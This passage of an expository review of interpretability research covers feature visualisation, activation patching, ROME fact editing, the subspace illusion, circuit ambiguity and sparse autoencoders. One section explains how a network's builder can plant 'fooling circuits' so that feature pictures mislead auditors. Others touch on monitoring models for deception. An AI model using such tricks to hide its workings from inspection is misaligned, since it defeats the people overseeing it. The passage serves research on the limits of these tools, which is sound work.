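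One habit that came out of this work is to use several datasets. *Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers* (2024) studies neurons that promote a particular next word, using examples from a collection with many kinds of text. Each neuron's top examples came from at least two of these kinds. The paper acknowledges that a neuron could still be misread if its strongest responses all came from one kind of text. Mixing datasets can even hide this problem, because the dataset with the highest activations may fill the whole list of top examples.

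The other habit is to sample examples across the whole range of activation. A neuron that responds strongly to questions about songs may respond moderately to hundreds of other things, which a list of its top ten examples leaves out. The five groups were a simple way to include them.

### Pictures made to excite a unit

For image classifiers, researchers can also generate an example instead of searching for one. *Feature Visualization* (2017), an influential guide to the method, starts from random noise and repeatedly changes the image x to raise the activation a of a chosen unit:

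x ← x + η × ∂a/∂x

Here η is a small step size, and the gradient is the one that a saliency map of that unit would show. A saliency map leaves the image unchanged, while this procedure changes it along the gradient over many steps. The guide argues for this procedure because photographs mix what causes a response with what accompanies it. For example, the top photographs for a unit that responds to dogs may also show many lawns, but an optimised picture need not include grass.

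Following the gradient without constraints produces fine-grained noise that excites the unit but means nothing to people. Developers therefore penalise sharp differences between neighbouring pixels, or shift, rotate and rescale the image slightly before each step so that only robust patterns survive. Some add a second network trained to produce realistic images, but then they cannot tell which network a detail came from.

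The guide itself warned that one picture can mislead. A unit whose picture resembled the top of a dog's head responded mainly to fur texture, and also to a spoon of similar texture and colour. Another responded to two types of animal face and to car bodies. In *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization* (Borowski, 2020), people shown such pictures predicted a unit's response correctly 82% of the time, against 50% by chance. The pictures were therefore informative, but people were more accurate, faster and more confident with a much simpler method, which was to show them photographs that strongly activated the unit.

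Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023), in *Don't trust your eyes*, showed that someone with access to a network can make its pictures show anything. Their "fooling circuit" combines a unit F that responds to feathers, a unit D that responds to donuts, and a small added classifier E that outputs 1 for photographs and 0 for optimised pictures. With a very large constant k, the new unit A is

A = ReLU(D − kE) + ReLU(F − k(1 − E))

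When the input is a photograph, the donut term is zero and the altered unit responds only to feathers. During optimisation the image never looks like a photograph, so the feather term is zero and the gradient leads towards a donut. The unit's feature picture therefore shows a donut, even though the unit detects feathers in photographs. Geirhos and colleagues altered every unit in the last layer of Inception-V1, an image classifier, in this way, and accuracy fell only from 69.1% to 68.7%. They could also replace the donut unit with a fixed pattern, such as the Mona Lisa.

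The researchers' second method of manipulating feature pictures needs no classifier. Optimised pictures usually excite units far more than photographs do, so they added units that stay inactive until activation exceeds any level seen in photographs. This gave all 512 units in one layer of ResNet-50, an image-recognition network, nearly identical pictures without changing its accuracy. As with attention weights, an auditor who relies on these pictures has to trust whoever built the network.

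Most networks contain no such traps, so Geirhos and colleagues also examined an unaltered Inception-V1. For each class, they compared the activations that the optimised picture produced in every layer with those that photographs of the class produced. They scaled similarity so that 0 was the level between photographs of different classes and 1 the level between photographs of the same class. Through roughly the first two thirds of the network, the pictures scored close to 0, meaning that they resembled photographs of their class about as little as photographs of other classes did. The score rose only in later layers.

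They concluded that the pictures do not explain how the network processes natural images. This goes slightly beyond what they measured, because a picture can contain the right parts in such unnatural amounts that the overall activations look different. But the result undermines the assumption that the picture and the photograph excite the unit through the same path in the network.

The theoretical limit also applies to unaltered networks. At best, optimisation finds the images that activate a unit most and least, and the activation values there. For example, two units with a single input x between 0 and 1 might both have their minimum of 0 at x = 0 and their maximum of 1 at x = 1. The first stays below 0.01 until x = 0.9 and then rises steeply, while the second rises above 0.99 by x = 0.1 and then slowly approaches 1. Feature visualisation gives the same result for both, but at x = 0.5 the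 first is almost 0 and the second almost 1.

Geirhos and colleagues proved that this happens for neural networks in general. Whatever rule a user applies to the extremes, some unit with the same extremes will make the rule wrong, somewhere, by at least

(maximum − minimum) / 2

A user who ignores the picture and always guesses the midpoint does no worse than one who uses it. The user also can't reliably tell from the picture whether a new image will bring the unit closer to its maximum or its minimum. Guarantees exist only for very simple functions, such as a straight line with one input. Like the impossibility theorem for attributions, this is a worst-case result, so it is compatible with Borowski's finding that pictures from a real network help people predict its responses.

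Geirhos and colleagues recommend using feature pictures to form hypotheses but not to confirm them, and always alongside other evidence such as real images. *Probing the Probes* (2025) follows this practice by optimising images for directions that probes have found and comparing them with natural examples.

*VITAL* (Görgün, Schiele and Fischer, 2025) adjusts the image until its activations in several layers have the same distribution as those of real images, instead of maximising activation. For inner neurons, it also uses layer-wise relevance propagation to exclude activations that do not matter to the neuron. For ResNet-50, a separate network named the right class for 67% of the resulting pictures, compared with 7% for the 2017 method and 69% for real photographs, and 58 people also found the pictures easier to understand. However, these tests mainly measure plausibility. An image fitted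 to photographs of a class may be recognisable because of the photographs, regardless of what the network has learned.

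## Activation patching and the subspace illusion, 2022 to 2025

Probes and lists of top examples show only correlations, so researchers turned to interventions. Amnesic probing deletes directions from a network's activations, which can leave later layers with values unlike any they received in training. Activation patching instead inserts an activation that the same network computed for another input.

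Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, explain the method with a language model that knows where famous landmarks are:

1. Run the model on "The Eiffel Tower is in" and store the activation of one component.
2. Run it on "The Colosseum is in", which it normally completes with "Rome".
3. Repeat the second run with the stored activation in place of the component's own, and let the later layers continue from there.
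4. Measure how far the output has moved from "Rome" towards "Paris".

If the model now answers "Paris", the component seems to matter for recalling locations, and if the answer doesn't change, it seems not to. Later work cast doubt on both inferences, and on the further inference that the best place to edit the model is where patching works best.

The usual components come from the transformer's design. A transformer keeps a running vector, called the residual stream, at every position in a text. Each layer adds two vectors to it, one from attention and one from an MLP, a small network that processes each position separately.

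### Tracing facts and editing them

Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, used a form of patching called causal tracing to find where GPT-2 XL, an OpenAI model with 1.5 billion parameters, recalls facts. One of their prompts was "The Space Needle is in downtown", which the model should complete with "Seattle". In the clean run they stored every activation. In the corrupted run they added random noise to the vectors for "The Space Needle", so that the model would probably get the city wrong. They then repeated the corrupted run many times, restoring a different clean activation each time:

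effect = P(Seattle, with noise and one activation restored) − P(Seattle, with noise)

Across 1,000 facts, the noise lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. Restoring the residual stream at layer 15, at the last token of the subject's name, recovered 8.7 points. Restoring MLP outputs at the same token recovered up to 6.6 points, while restoring attention outputs recovered only 1.6. Meng and colleagues inferred that MLPs in the middle layers recall facts about a subject when the model processes the last token of its name, and that attention later copies the result to the end of the prompt.

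To test this, they edited facts in those MLPs with a method they called ROME (Rank-One Model Editing). It treats the MLP's second weight matrix W as a memory that returns the value Wk for a key k, where the key is the activation that represents the subject. To move the Space Needle to Paris, ROME searches for a value v\* that makes the model answer "Paris", and then changes W so that the subject's key k\* returns v\*. Leaving out a correction for how other keys are distributed, the new matrix is

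W′ = W + (v\* − Wk\*)k\*ᵀ / (k\*ᵀk\*)

Multiplying W′ by k\* gives v\*, while any key at right angles to k\* returns the same value as before.

Meng and colleagues tried this on 7,500 false facts. After almost every edit, the model preferred the new answer to the true one, and it also did so for 96.4% of rephrased prompts. For similar subjects that the edit should not have affected, it preferred the true answer in 75.4% of cases, compared with 78.1% before editing. Edits generalised best at layer 18, close to the site found by tracing. They took these results as evidence that they understood both where and how the model stores facts.

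That agreement was between averages over many facts. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, checked whether it also held fact by fact. They used 652 facts known to GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters. Tracing placed many of these facts outside layers 4 to 9, where ROME and its successor normally edit this model. For each fact, they measured the tracing effect at several layers, edited the fact at each of those layers, and scored the edit:

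rewrite score = (p after − p before) / (1 − p before)

Here p is the probability of the new, false answer. They then measured how well the choice of layer and the tracing effect predicted the score.

| Predictor | Variance in edit success explained |
|---|---|
| Layer edited | 94.7% |
| Tracing effect | 1.6% |
| Both | 94.8% |

At layer 6, where ROME normally edits GPT-J, edits worked slightly less well for facts with a stronger tracing effect at that layer (a correlation of −0.13).

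The table alone makes the evidence against tracing look stronger than it is, because ROME's average score was above 96% at every layer tested except the last, which left little variation for tracing to predict. But Hase and colleagues also tried three other editing methods and four other goals, such as erasing a fact or strengthening it. Across all the combinations, the choice of layer explained 58.5% of the variance on average, and tracing explained at most another 3.2 points. Tracing did best when they designed the editing goal to resemble it, by training the model to give the right answer despite noise on the subject.

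Tracing can still be right about where a model retrieves a fact. Suppose each city's final score is the sum of what the layers add to it, and only layer 5 retrieves the Space Needle's location, adding 4 to "Seattle". Tracing correctly points to layer 5. But an edit at layer 12 that adds 6 to "Paris" changes the answer, although layer 12 stored nothing about the Space Needle. Hase and colleagues suggest that edits override information from other layers in roughly this way, but they leave the hypothesis for others to test. On their view, tracing shows where a model carries information, and editing shows where an intervention can change its output. ROME's success is therefore weak evidence that Meng and colleagues found the right location, but it does not count against the tracing results.

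### A patch that works through an unused direction

A whole component usually carries many features at once, so researchers began to patch single directions within it. If h is the activation in the run being altered, h′ is the one from the other run, and v is a direction of length 1, the patched activation is

h + (v·h′ − v·h)v

The patch changes an activation only along a direction v. Distributed alignment search (DAS) trains v until the patch changes the output in the intended way. Makelov and colleagues showed that such a patch can succeed even when the network does not normally use v.

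Their simplest example is a network that takes a number x, computes three hidden values (x, 0, x), and outputs h₃ + 2h₂. The output always equals x, and x reaches it only through the third hidden value. The first varies with the input but has no effect on the output, and the second would affect the output but is always zero.

Take x = 1 and patch from a run with x′ = −1, along v = (1, 1, 0)/√2. The hidden values in the two runs are (1, 0, 1) and (−1, 0, −1), and their projections on v are 1/√2 and −1/√2. The difference is −√2, so the patch adds

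−√2 × (1, 1, 0)/√2 = (−1, −1, 0)

The hidden values become (0, −1, 1), and the output is 1 + 2 × (−1) = −1, the same as for x′.

| Direction patched | Hidden values afterwards | Output |
|---|---|---|
| First value only | (−1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| Second value only | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| Third value only | (1, 0, −1) | −1 |
| (1, 1, 0)/√2 | (0, −1, 1) | −1 |

Neither of the first two values has any effect when patched alone. Patching along a single direction that combines them succeeds completely, because the first value supplies the difference between the inputs and the patch writes part of that difference into the second. Makelov and colleagues call the first direction "disconnected" and the second "dormant". No input could produce the patched hidden values (0, −1, 1), since the second value is always zero without patching. The main advantage of patching a whole component is that the network really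 computed the inserted activation, and patching a single direction can lose this advantage.

This can happen in transformer MLPs because many of their dimensions are disconnected from the output. In GPT-2 Small, each MLP has 3,072 activations at a position, and the next weight matrix reduces them to 768 numbers, so at least 2,304 dimensions, three quarters of the total, don't affect the output.

Makelov and colleagues looked for the effect in GPT-2 Small using unfinished sentences like "Mary and John went to the store, and John gave some milk to". The correct next word is "Mary", the name that isn't repeated. Earlier research had found that attention heads in layers 7 and 8 signal the position of the repeated name, and that later heads use this signal to predict the other name. The MLP in layer 8 lies between these two groups of heads but had seemed to contribute little. Makelov and colleagues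 used DAS to find one direction for name position in that MLP and another in the residual stream after layer 8. They also patched only the part of each direction that later weights can read. For the residual stream, they approximated this by the part read by the three main heads that predict the name.

The table shows how much of the model's preference for the right name each patch removed, measured in log-odds, and how often the model switched to the wrong name. Removing more than 100% of the preference means the model preferred the wrong name on average.

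| Patched | Preference removed | Answers switched |
|---|---|---|
| Whole MLP activation | −8% | 0.0% |
| MLP direction | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| Readable part of MLP direction | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Whole residual stream | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| Residual-stream direction | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| Readable part of residual-stream direction | 127.5% | 63.1% |

The MLP direction lost most of its effect when its disconnected part was removed, and patching the whole MLP slightly strengthened the right answer. The residual-stream direction kept nearly all of its effect. Makelov and colleagues also replaced the MLP's weights with random numbers and still found a direction that worked, and its effect was even stronger. This null control shows that finding such a direction is not evidence of what the MLP learned.

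They found the same pattern for facts in GPT-2 XL. Patching one direction in an MLP could make the model output Rome as the location of the Eiffel Tower, but patching only the part of that direction that affects the MLP's output, or patching the whole MLP, could not. They then showed that in layers 20 to 35 a ROME edit acts much like an intervention along a single direction, and that this intervention fails almost completely without the direction's disconnected part. This suggests a mechanism for Hase and colleagues' finding, since an edit can activate a dormant pathway in a layer whether or not that layer stores the fact.

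### The reply from the developers of DAS

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, objected to the word "illusion" and to the test behind it. They argued that the test would reject even the third hidden value in the small network, which plainly carries the signal. The output weights are (0, 2, 1), so the readable part of the direction (0, 0, 1) is (0, 0.4, 0.2). With x = 1 and x′ = 5, patching along this part raises the output from 1 to 1.8 instead of 5, only 20% of the full effect.

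This result depends on the length of the vector. The patching formula requires a direction of length 1, and (0, 0.4, 0.2) has a length of about 0.45. Rescaled, it becomes (0, 2, 1)/√5, and the patch adds

(5/√5 − 1/√5) × (0, 2, 1)/√5 = (0, 1.6, 0.8)

The output is then 1 + 3.2 + 0.8 = 5, so the whole effect remains. Rescaling removes the loss, contrary to the claim in a footnote to the reply that it would make the loss larger.

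Even with the correction, the test can't separate the genuine direction from the illusory one in this network. The output depends on only one direction, so after rescaling, the illusory direction (1, 1, 0)/√2 has the same readable part as the genuine one and also keeps its full effect. Without rescaling, it would keep 40% of its effect, more than the genuine direction would. The test is more informative for GPT-2 Small, where the readable part of the MLP's activations has 768 dimensions and the readable part of the MLP direction lost most of its effect.

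Wu and colleagues also pointed out that the small network permits more than one description. Its hidden values can be split into a part along the illusory direction and a remainder:

(x, 0, x) = (x/2, x/2, 0) + (x/2, −x/2, x)

The first part adds 2 × x/2 = x to the output, and the second adds −x + x = 0. On this description, the "illusory" direction carries the whole signal and everything else cancels out. Makelov and colleagues had acknowledged this for the small network. For real models, they had already argued that such exact cancellation would have to occur in many MLPs, which they thought unlikely. The experiment with random weights supports them, because training cannot have put a cancelling signal into randomised weights.

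The two groups also disagreed about the size of the effect. Wu and colleagues regarded switching 4.2% of answers as a failure to find anything, because GPT-2 Small gets 91.6% of these sentences right and DAS had reached about 85% in other work. They correctly added that the log-odds measure can show a 50% effect when a probability moves only from 0.505 to 0.5025. In this case, however, GPT-2 Small favours the right name by about 33 to 1 on average, and halving the log-odds lowers this to about 6 to 1. The patch had a real effect, but it was rarely large enough to change the answer. Makelov and colleagues considered this substantial for one component, because several components usually send the same signal. Still, anyone who judged DAS by the number of answers switched would have rejected the MLP direction. When Wu and colleagues repeated the search, they switched 70% of answers with a residual-stream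 direction and 4% with an MLP direction, so both groups would trust the residual-stream direction.

Their criticism of the experiment on facts is stronger. Makelov and colleagues had trained each direction on a single pair of facts and tested it on the same pair, so the direction might only mean "give the other prompt's answer". The experiment shows that a patch can succeed for a bad reason, but it is weak evidence about DAS trained properly on many examples. The objection does not apply to the experiment on names, which used new names and sentence templates for testing.

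### Backup pathways

Redundancy can cause the opposite error to the subspace illusion by making an important component look unused. In the small network from *The Dead Salmons*, for example, either of two nodes was enough to produce the right output. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) found a more active form of redundancy in a language model with 7 billion parameters. They compared two measures for each layer. The direct effect is what the layer's output itself adds to the score of the model's preferred next word. The total effect is how much that score changes when they replace the layer's output with outputs from other prompts and let the later layers respond.

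For most layers and prompts, removing a layer did less damage than losing its direct contribution alone should have done, even though removal could also disrupt later layers. In one example, replacing the output of the attention in layer 18 made the attention in layer 20 contribute more. Some late MLPs, which normally lower the score of the preferred word, also lowered it less. In the middle layers, these two responses together restored about 70% of the lost score, so removing a layer that normally adds 10 to the score would lower the score by only about 3.

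Earlier researchers had attributed such backups to dropout, which trains a network to cope with missing units, but this model had been trained without it. McGrath and colleagues leave the cause open. They warn that a small effect does not show that a component is unimportant, and that more important components may be better protected. It is also unclear whether to credit a prediction to the layer that normally makes it or to the one that takes over.

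### Eighty-five circuits for one function

Researchers often combine the results of many patches into a circuit, a part of the network that reproduces a certain behaviour. Patching every component separately is slow, so some estimate the effects from gradients. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) asked whether the usual criteria single out one circuit. They trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons to compute XOR, which is 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1. A network could do this by checking that at least one input is 1 and that they are not both 1, or by checking separately for "first but not second" and "second but not first".

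The network was small enough for Méloux and colleagues to try every possible circuit. They found 85 that computed XOR perfectly with the rest of the network deleted. On average, each circuit's neurons could be read as logic gates in about 536 consistent ways. They also started from two candidate algorithms and searched for neurons that responded to interventions exactly as each algorithm's steps would. Both algorithms fitted the network perfectly, in 159 ways altogether.

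Larger networks made the problem worse. The median number of circuit-based explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 as the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five. Training a network on several functions at once reduced the number, but none of the trained networks in the main comparison had exactly one circuit-based explanation.

The count of circuits probably overstates the ambiguity. A circuit that can do the job alone may not be the one the full network relies on, and a stricter test would also require that the omitted parts make no difference. The 159 matches are harder to dismiss because they passed a test based on interventions. Results from networks this small may also not apply to language models, but Méloux and colleagues found 3,209 valid circuits in just the last few layers of a larger network that distinguishes handwritten zeros from ones. They doubt that choosing the smallest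 circuit would resolve the ambiguity, since one extra neuron is a weak reason to reject a different explanation.

### Alignment maps that fit random networks

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, reached a more general result about causal abstraction, the theory behind DAS. In this theory, a network implements an algorithm if changing a variable in the algorithm always has the same effect as changing the corresponding part of the network's activations. An alignment map specifies which part corresponds to which variable. Researchers apply the map to the activations, patch some of the transformed numbers, and apply the inverse map to turn the result back into ordinary activations. DAS allows only linear maps, in effect rotations, but causal abstraction allows any invertible map.

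Sutter and colleagues proved that, without the linear restriction, any algorithm for a task can match any network that solves the task. The proof makes four further assumptions:

- The possible inputs can be listed, as texts and digital images can.
- Different inputs produce different activations in every layer.
- Every layer has activations that lead to each possible output.
- The network has enough layers and neurons to accommodate the algorithm's steps in order.

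Roughly, the proof works because an activation that differs for every input identifies the input. A sufficiently flexible map can therefore use the activation to look up the values that the algorithm would compute for that input, and relabel the activation with them. After a patch, the map can output an activation that makes the later layers produce the output the algorithm requires. The map can thus carry out the algorithm's computation itself, as long as the network keeps its inputs distinguishable.

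The experiments went beyond the theorem by including networks that could not do the task. On sentences like the one about Mary and John, a flexible map matched an algorithm perfectly to language models with random weights. It also matched the algorithm to two small trained models that had never learned the task. In the model that Sutter and colleagues followed through training, linear maps came close to a perfect match only once training was complete. On a different task, however, one algorithm stayed at about 50% accuracy with every kind of map. Sutter and colleagues attribute this failure to the limited capacity of the map they used.

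Hewitt and Liang had found the same problem with probes, where a powerful tool learns the task itself, and moving from correlation to intervention did not remove it. Using only linear maps helps, but it assumes that networks store information linearly, and there is evidence that they do not always. It also does not prevent the subspace illusion, which requires only one direction.

### Proposed safeguards

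Makelov and colleagues recommend searching for directions in the residual stream, where no earlier component can send the same signal past the patch by another route. They also call for evidence beyond a change in the model's output. For their residual-stream direction, they checked that the attention heads known to send the position signal wrote to it. Wu and colleagues also recommend training a direction on many examples and testing it on separate ones, as is standard in machine learning.

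*The Dead Salmons* proposes controls more specific than a fully random network, such as randomising a single block of layers or using a partly trained copy. If a patch works equally well after the block it targets is randomised, its success does not depend on what that block learned.

When backup components compensate for a removed one, the model's final output may show little of the loss. McGrath and colleagues therefore advise measuring how later layers respond to the removal.

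No experimental control guarantees a unique explanation. Méloux and colleagues suggest that researchers who only want to predict or control a network may not need a unique explanation, if they state that aim. Those who claim to have found the mechanism should test it against several independent criteria and show by intervention that the parts they left out do not matter.

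## How sparse autoencoders work and what they were expected to do, 2022 to 2024

Circuit analysis requires choosing which parts of a model to study, and single neurons are often a poor choice. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that responded to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. Researchers call such neurons polysemantic. They use sparse autoencoders (SAEs) to try to replace neurons, as units of study, with a much larger set of directions that each have one meaning. They expected such directions to exist because of the superposition hypothesis.

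### More directions than dimensions

A layer with two numbers has room for only two directions at right angles. Three concepts can still share the layer if their directions point 120 degrees apart:

u₁ = (1, 0), u₂ = (−0.5, 0.87), u₃ = (−0.5, −0.87)

A later layer can measure how strongly a concept is present by taking the dot product of the activation with the concept's direction. If only the first concept is present, the activation is (1, 0) and the three dot products are 1, −0.5 and −0.5. The last two are interference, because those concepts are absent. Both are negative, so a ReLU sets them to zero and the result is correct.

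If the first two concepts are both present, the activation is (0.5, 0.87) and the readings after the ReLU are 0.5, 0.5 and 0, so both concepts appear at half strength. If all three are present, their directions cancel and the activation is (0, 0). The arrangement works well only for concepts that rarely occur together.

Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, showed that training can produce such arrangements. Their small networks had to compress a list of artificial features x into fewer dimensions and then recover it:

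x′ = ReLU(WᵀWx + b)

Each column of W is the direction of one feature. With five features and two dimensions, the arrangement of these directions depended on how often the features occurred. When the features were always present, the network stored the two most important ones at right angles and dropped the rest. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it stored four of them as two pairs of opposite directions. At 90%, it stored all five, with their directions pointing to the corners of a pentagon. Without the ReLU, storing more features than there are dimensions never improves a network of this kind.

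Large models have room for many more features, because the number of nearly perpendicular directions grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. If language models use this room, most features will be spread over many neurons, and most neurons will respond to many features. Elhage and colleagues demonstrated superposition only in very small networks and wrote that it was "very unclear" what would carry over to real ones. Later work has also challenged the hypothesis.

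### Encoder, decoder and loss

An SAE reverses the compression. It takes an activation x and computes a strength for each of its n latents, where n is usually much larger than the number of dimensions:

f = ReLU(W_enc(x − b_dec) + b_enc)

This is the encoder. The decoder then rebuilds the activation by adding up the latents' directions, which are the columns of W_dec, in proportion to their strengths:

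x̂ = W_dec f + b_dec

The language model stays fixed while training adjusts the SAE's matrices and biases, often on billions of activations, to minimise

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + … + fₙ)

The first term is the squared reconstruction error. The second, the L1 penalty, increases with the latents' strengths, which keeps all but a few latents inactive for any one input. The directions must have length 1 because otherwise training could shrink the penalty just by making the strengths tiny and the directions very long.

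Suppose an SAE has three latents with the directions u₁, u₂ and u₃, its encoder uses the same directions, and all biases are zero. For the activation (2, 0), the encoder computes 2, −1 and −1, and the ReLU leaves f = (2, 0, 0). The decoder returns 2u₁ = (2, 0), so the error is zero. With λ = 0.4, the loss is 0.4 × 2 = 0.8.

The penalty also leads training towards these directions. The activation 2u₂ is (−1, 1.73). A dictionary with the directions (−1, 0) and (0, 1) can rebuild it exactly with strengths of 1 and 1.73, but the penalty is then 0.4 × 2.73 = 1.09. A latent along u₂ can rebuild it with a strength of 2, for a penalty of only 0.8. Training therefore favours directions along which many activations lie. The loss does not measure what the model does with those activations, so a latent could describe a pattern in the text that later layers do not use.

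Many papers use "feature" both for something the network stores and for an entry in an SAE's dictionary. "Latent" is the neutral word for the entry because it leaves open whether the two match.

### Shrinkage, dead latents and absorption

The penalty also distorts the strengths. For the activation (2, 0), the loss as a function of the first latent's strength is

(2 − f₁)² + 0.4f₁

This is lowest at f₁ = 1.8, where it is 0.04 + 0.72 = 0.76, slightly less than the 0.8 for a perfect reconstruction. Training therefore makes SAEs underestimate strengths, which is called shrinkage. *Improving Sparse Decomposition of Language Model Activations with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues, 2024) separated choosing which latents are active from estimating their strengths, and applied the penalty only to the choice. The resulting SAEs needed half as many active latents for similar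 reconstruction quality.

*Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2024) removed the penalty. Its TopK SAE keeps the k largest strengths, sets the rest to zero, and minimises only the reconstruction error. With k = 1, the example gives f = (2, 0, 0), and no penalty shrinks the 2. But every token gets exactly k latents, however simple or complex its context, which Gao and colleagues thought was probably not ideal.

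The JumpReLU SAE lets the number of active latents vary by giving each latent a threshold θ. A value above θ stays as it is, and anything lower becomes zero. With θ = 0.5, a value of 2 stays at 2, while a value of 0.3 becomes zero. An ordinary ReLU could remove the 0.3 only with a negative bias, which would also lower the 2. The penalty counts the active latents instead of adding up their strengths, so it does not cause shrinkage. In *Jumping Ahead*, Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) found that JumpReLU SAEs reconstructed activations from Google's Gemma 2 9B more accurately at a given sparsity than the gated or TopK versions.

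Large dictionaries also tend to contain dead latents, which never activate. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) found that about 65% of the 34 million latents in the largest dictionary for *Scaling Monosemanticity* were dead, meaning inactive on a sample of 10 million tokens. Gao and colleagues found that up to 90% of latents were dead without countermeasures. They reduced this to 7% in a dictionary of 16 million latents by starting the encoder as a transposed copy of the decoder and by training dead latents to reconstruct what the active ones missed.

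Another defect, absorption, makes it harder to tell what a latent means. Suppose "city" has the direction (1, 0) and "Paris" adds (0, 1), so that the activation for Paris is (1, 1). Separate latents for the two need a total strength of 2, but a single latent along the diagonal needs only 1.41. The penalty is therefore lower with a Paris latent that absorbs the city direction. The city latent then stays inactive on Paris, so anyone using it to detect cities will miss Paris.

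Matryoshka SAEs address absorption by nesting smaller dictionaries inside larger ones (Bussmann et al., 2025, *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*). The first m₁ latents have to reconstruct the activation on their own, as do the first m₂, and so on up to the full dictionary. If the smallest dictionary includes the city latent but not the Paris latent, the city latent has to be active on Paris to keep the error low. This encourages early latents to stay general, but *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) points out that it doesn't guarantee the same latents from one training run to the next.

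### How a language model labels and scores latents

Training produces latents without names, and there are far too many for people to label. Bricken and colleagues, who worked at the AI company Anthropic, used its language model Claude:

1. Claude sees passages marked with the latent's activation on each token and writes a short description of what the latent responds to.
2. Given only this description and new passages, Claude predicts the activation on each token.
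3. The score is the rank correlation between the predicted and the actual activations.

Each latent's score came from 60 passages of nine tokens. Half of them spanned the latent's whole range of activation, to guard against the illusion that Bolukbasi and colleagues had found in BERT. Templeton and colleagues added a simpler check, in which a newer Claude model rated how well a description matched the text that activated a latent, from 0 (irrelevant) to 3 (a clean match).

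Both kinds of score can reward descriptions that are too broad. Gao and colleagues mention a latent that was active at the end of "don't stop" and "can't stop". An earlier version of the prediction method gave the description "stop" a high score because it covered every case in which the latent was active, even though it would also wrongly predict activity on "bus stop". The 0-to-3 rating has the same weakness because it is based only on text on which the latent is active. Templeton and colleagues acknowledged that they had trouble measuring how reliably a latent responds when its concept is present. In a 2024 progress update, Google DeepMind's interpretability team called automated labelling useful but warned of systematic biases.

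### From one layer to GPT-4

Bricken and colleagues trained SAEs on a one-layer transformer with 512 MLP neurons, using dictionaries of up to 131,072 latents. One latent responded to Arabic script. Arabic script made up 0.13% of all tokens, but 81% of the tokens on which the latent was active and 98% of those on which it was highly active. Setting the latent to zero made the model worse at predicting Arabic text. No single neuron behaved similarly. A second network, trained from different random starting values, had a latent whose activations correlated with those of the first at 0.91.

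The researchers had picked these latents because they were easy cases. One of them also rated a broader sample of latents and neurons without knowing which was which. The median score was 12 for latents and 0 for neurons, on a scale where anything above 8 seemed quite interpretable. As a control, the researchers shuffled the model's weights and trained another SAE. Many of the resulting latents responded to a single token, and the researchers could find no sensible description for the others. This is good evidence that training had created some of the structure in the activations, although the researchers only inspected the control's latents and did not score them.

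Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues reported in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) that their latents scored better on automated labelling than units from comparable methods. They also reported that they could trace a given behaviour to specific latents more precisely.

Researchers did not yet know whether SAEs would work on large models. Templeton and colleagues applied them to the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model, with dictionaries of about 1, 4 and 34 million latents. On average, fewer than 300 latents were active per token. One latent responded to mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages and to pictures of it, even though the SAE's training data contained only text.

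They then steered the model by fixing single latents at chosen values. With the bridge latent at ten times its normal maximum, Claude described itself as the Golden Gate Bridge. Another latent responded to many kinds of error in computer code. Raising it made the model invent an error message for correct code, and lowering it on faulty code made the model give the output the code would have produced without the bug. Claude normally claimed to have forgotten a word when asked to, but raising a latent for inner conflict made it reveal the word and explain that it could not forget.

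Steering shows that a latent's direction can affect behaviour in line with its label. It is weaker evidence about what the latent normally does, because steering sets it to several times its maximum value, which never happens in ordinary use. Setting a latent to zero avoids this problem. Templeton and colleagues did this with the unfinished text "John says, 'I want to be alone right now.' John feels" and measured how much the model preferred "sad" to "happy". The two latents with the largest effect were one for wanting to be alone and one for sadness.

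A month later, Gao and colleagues published their dictionary of 16 million latents for GPT-4. In tests on the much smaller GPT-2, larger dictionaries generally did better on several quality measures, including how well single latents matched known categories of text. Google DeepMind's team had named scaling SAEs as one of its two main goals. In 2024 the company released Gemma Scope, a public collection of JumpReLU SAEs for its Gemma 2 models, which let researchers elsewhere study large dictionaries without paying to train them.

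### The hope for a complete list

The greatest hope was for a canonical list of a model's concepts, with one entry for each. The list would not depend on who trained the SAE or how large they made it. One version of this hope was "enumerative safety", which Cunningham and colleagues called an ambitious dream. Under it, if people had a complete list of a model's features and understood its computations in terms of them, they could guarantee that the model would not deceive anyone or do other dangerous things.

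Researchers also had less demanding hopes for SAEs. Bricken and colleagues wanted to monitor a model for particular features and change its behaviour predictably. Templeton and colleagues hoped that interpretability could become a "test set for safety", showing whether a model that seems safe in training will stay safe in use. They also saw an advantage over linear probes, because an SAE needs no labelled examples and might reveal concepts that nobody had thought to look for. They found that SAE latents usually steered the model better than directions computed from the same few examples, but they did not compare the latents with probes trained on plenty of data.

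The developers knew of serious obstacles to finding every feature. Claude 3 Sonnet could name every London borough, but Templeton and colleagues found latents for only about 60% of them, even in the largest dictionary. Rare concepts were the most likely to be missing. The researchers estimated that a concept mentioned once in a billion tokens would need a dictionary with about a billion live latents, and that finding all the features could take much more computation than training the model.

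The entries also changed with the size of the dictionary. A single latent for San Francisco in the smallest dictionary corresponded to two in the next and eleven in the largest. The method provides no way to tell which version is right, and a lower loss doesn't settle it. Gao and colleagues noted that an infinitely large dictionary could rebuild every activation perfectly using one latent per activation, by having a latent for every possible direction and strength, but would explain nothing. Bricken and colleagues took no position on whether models are really made of features or whether features are just a convenient description.

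### Reconstruction error as lost training compute

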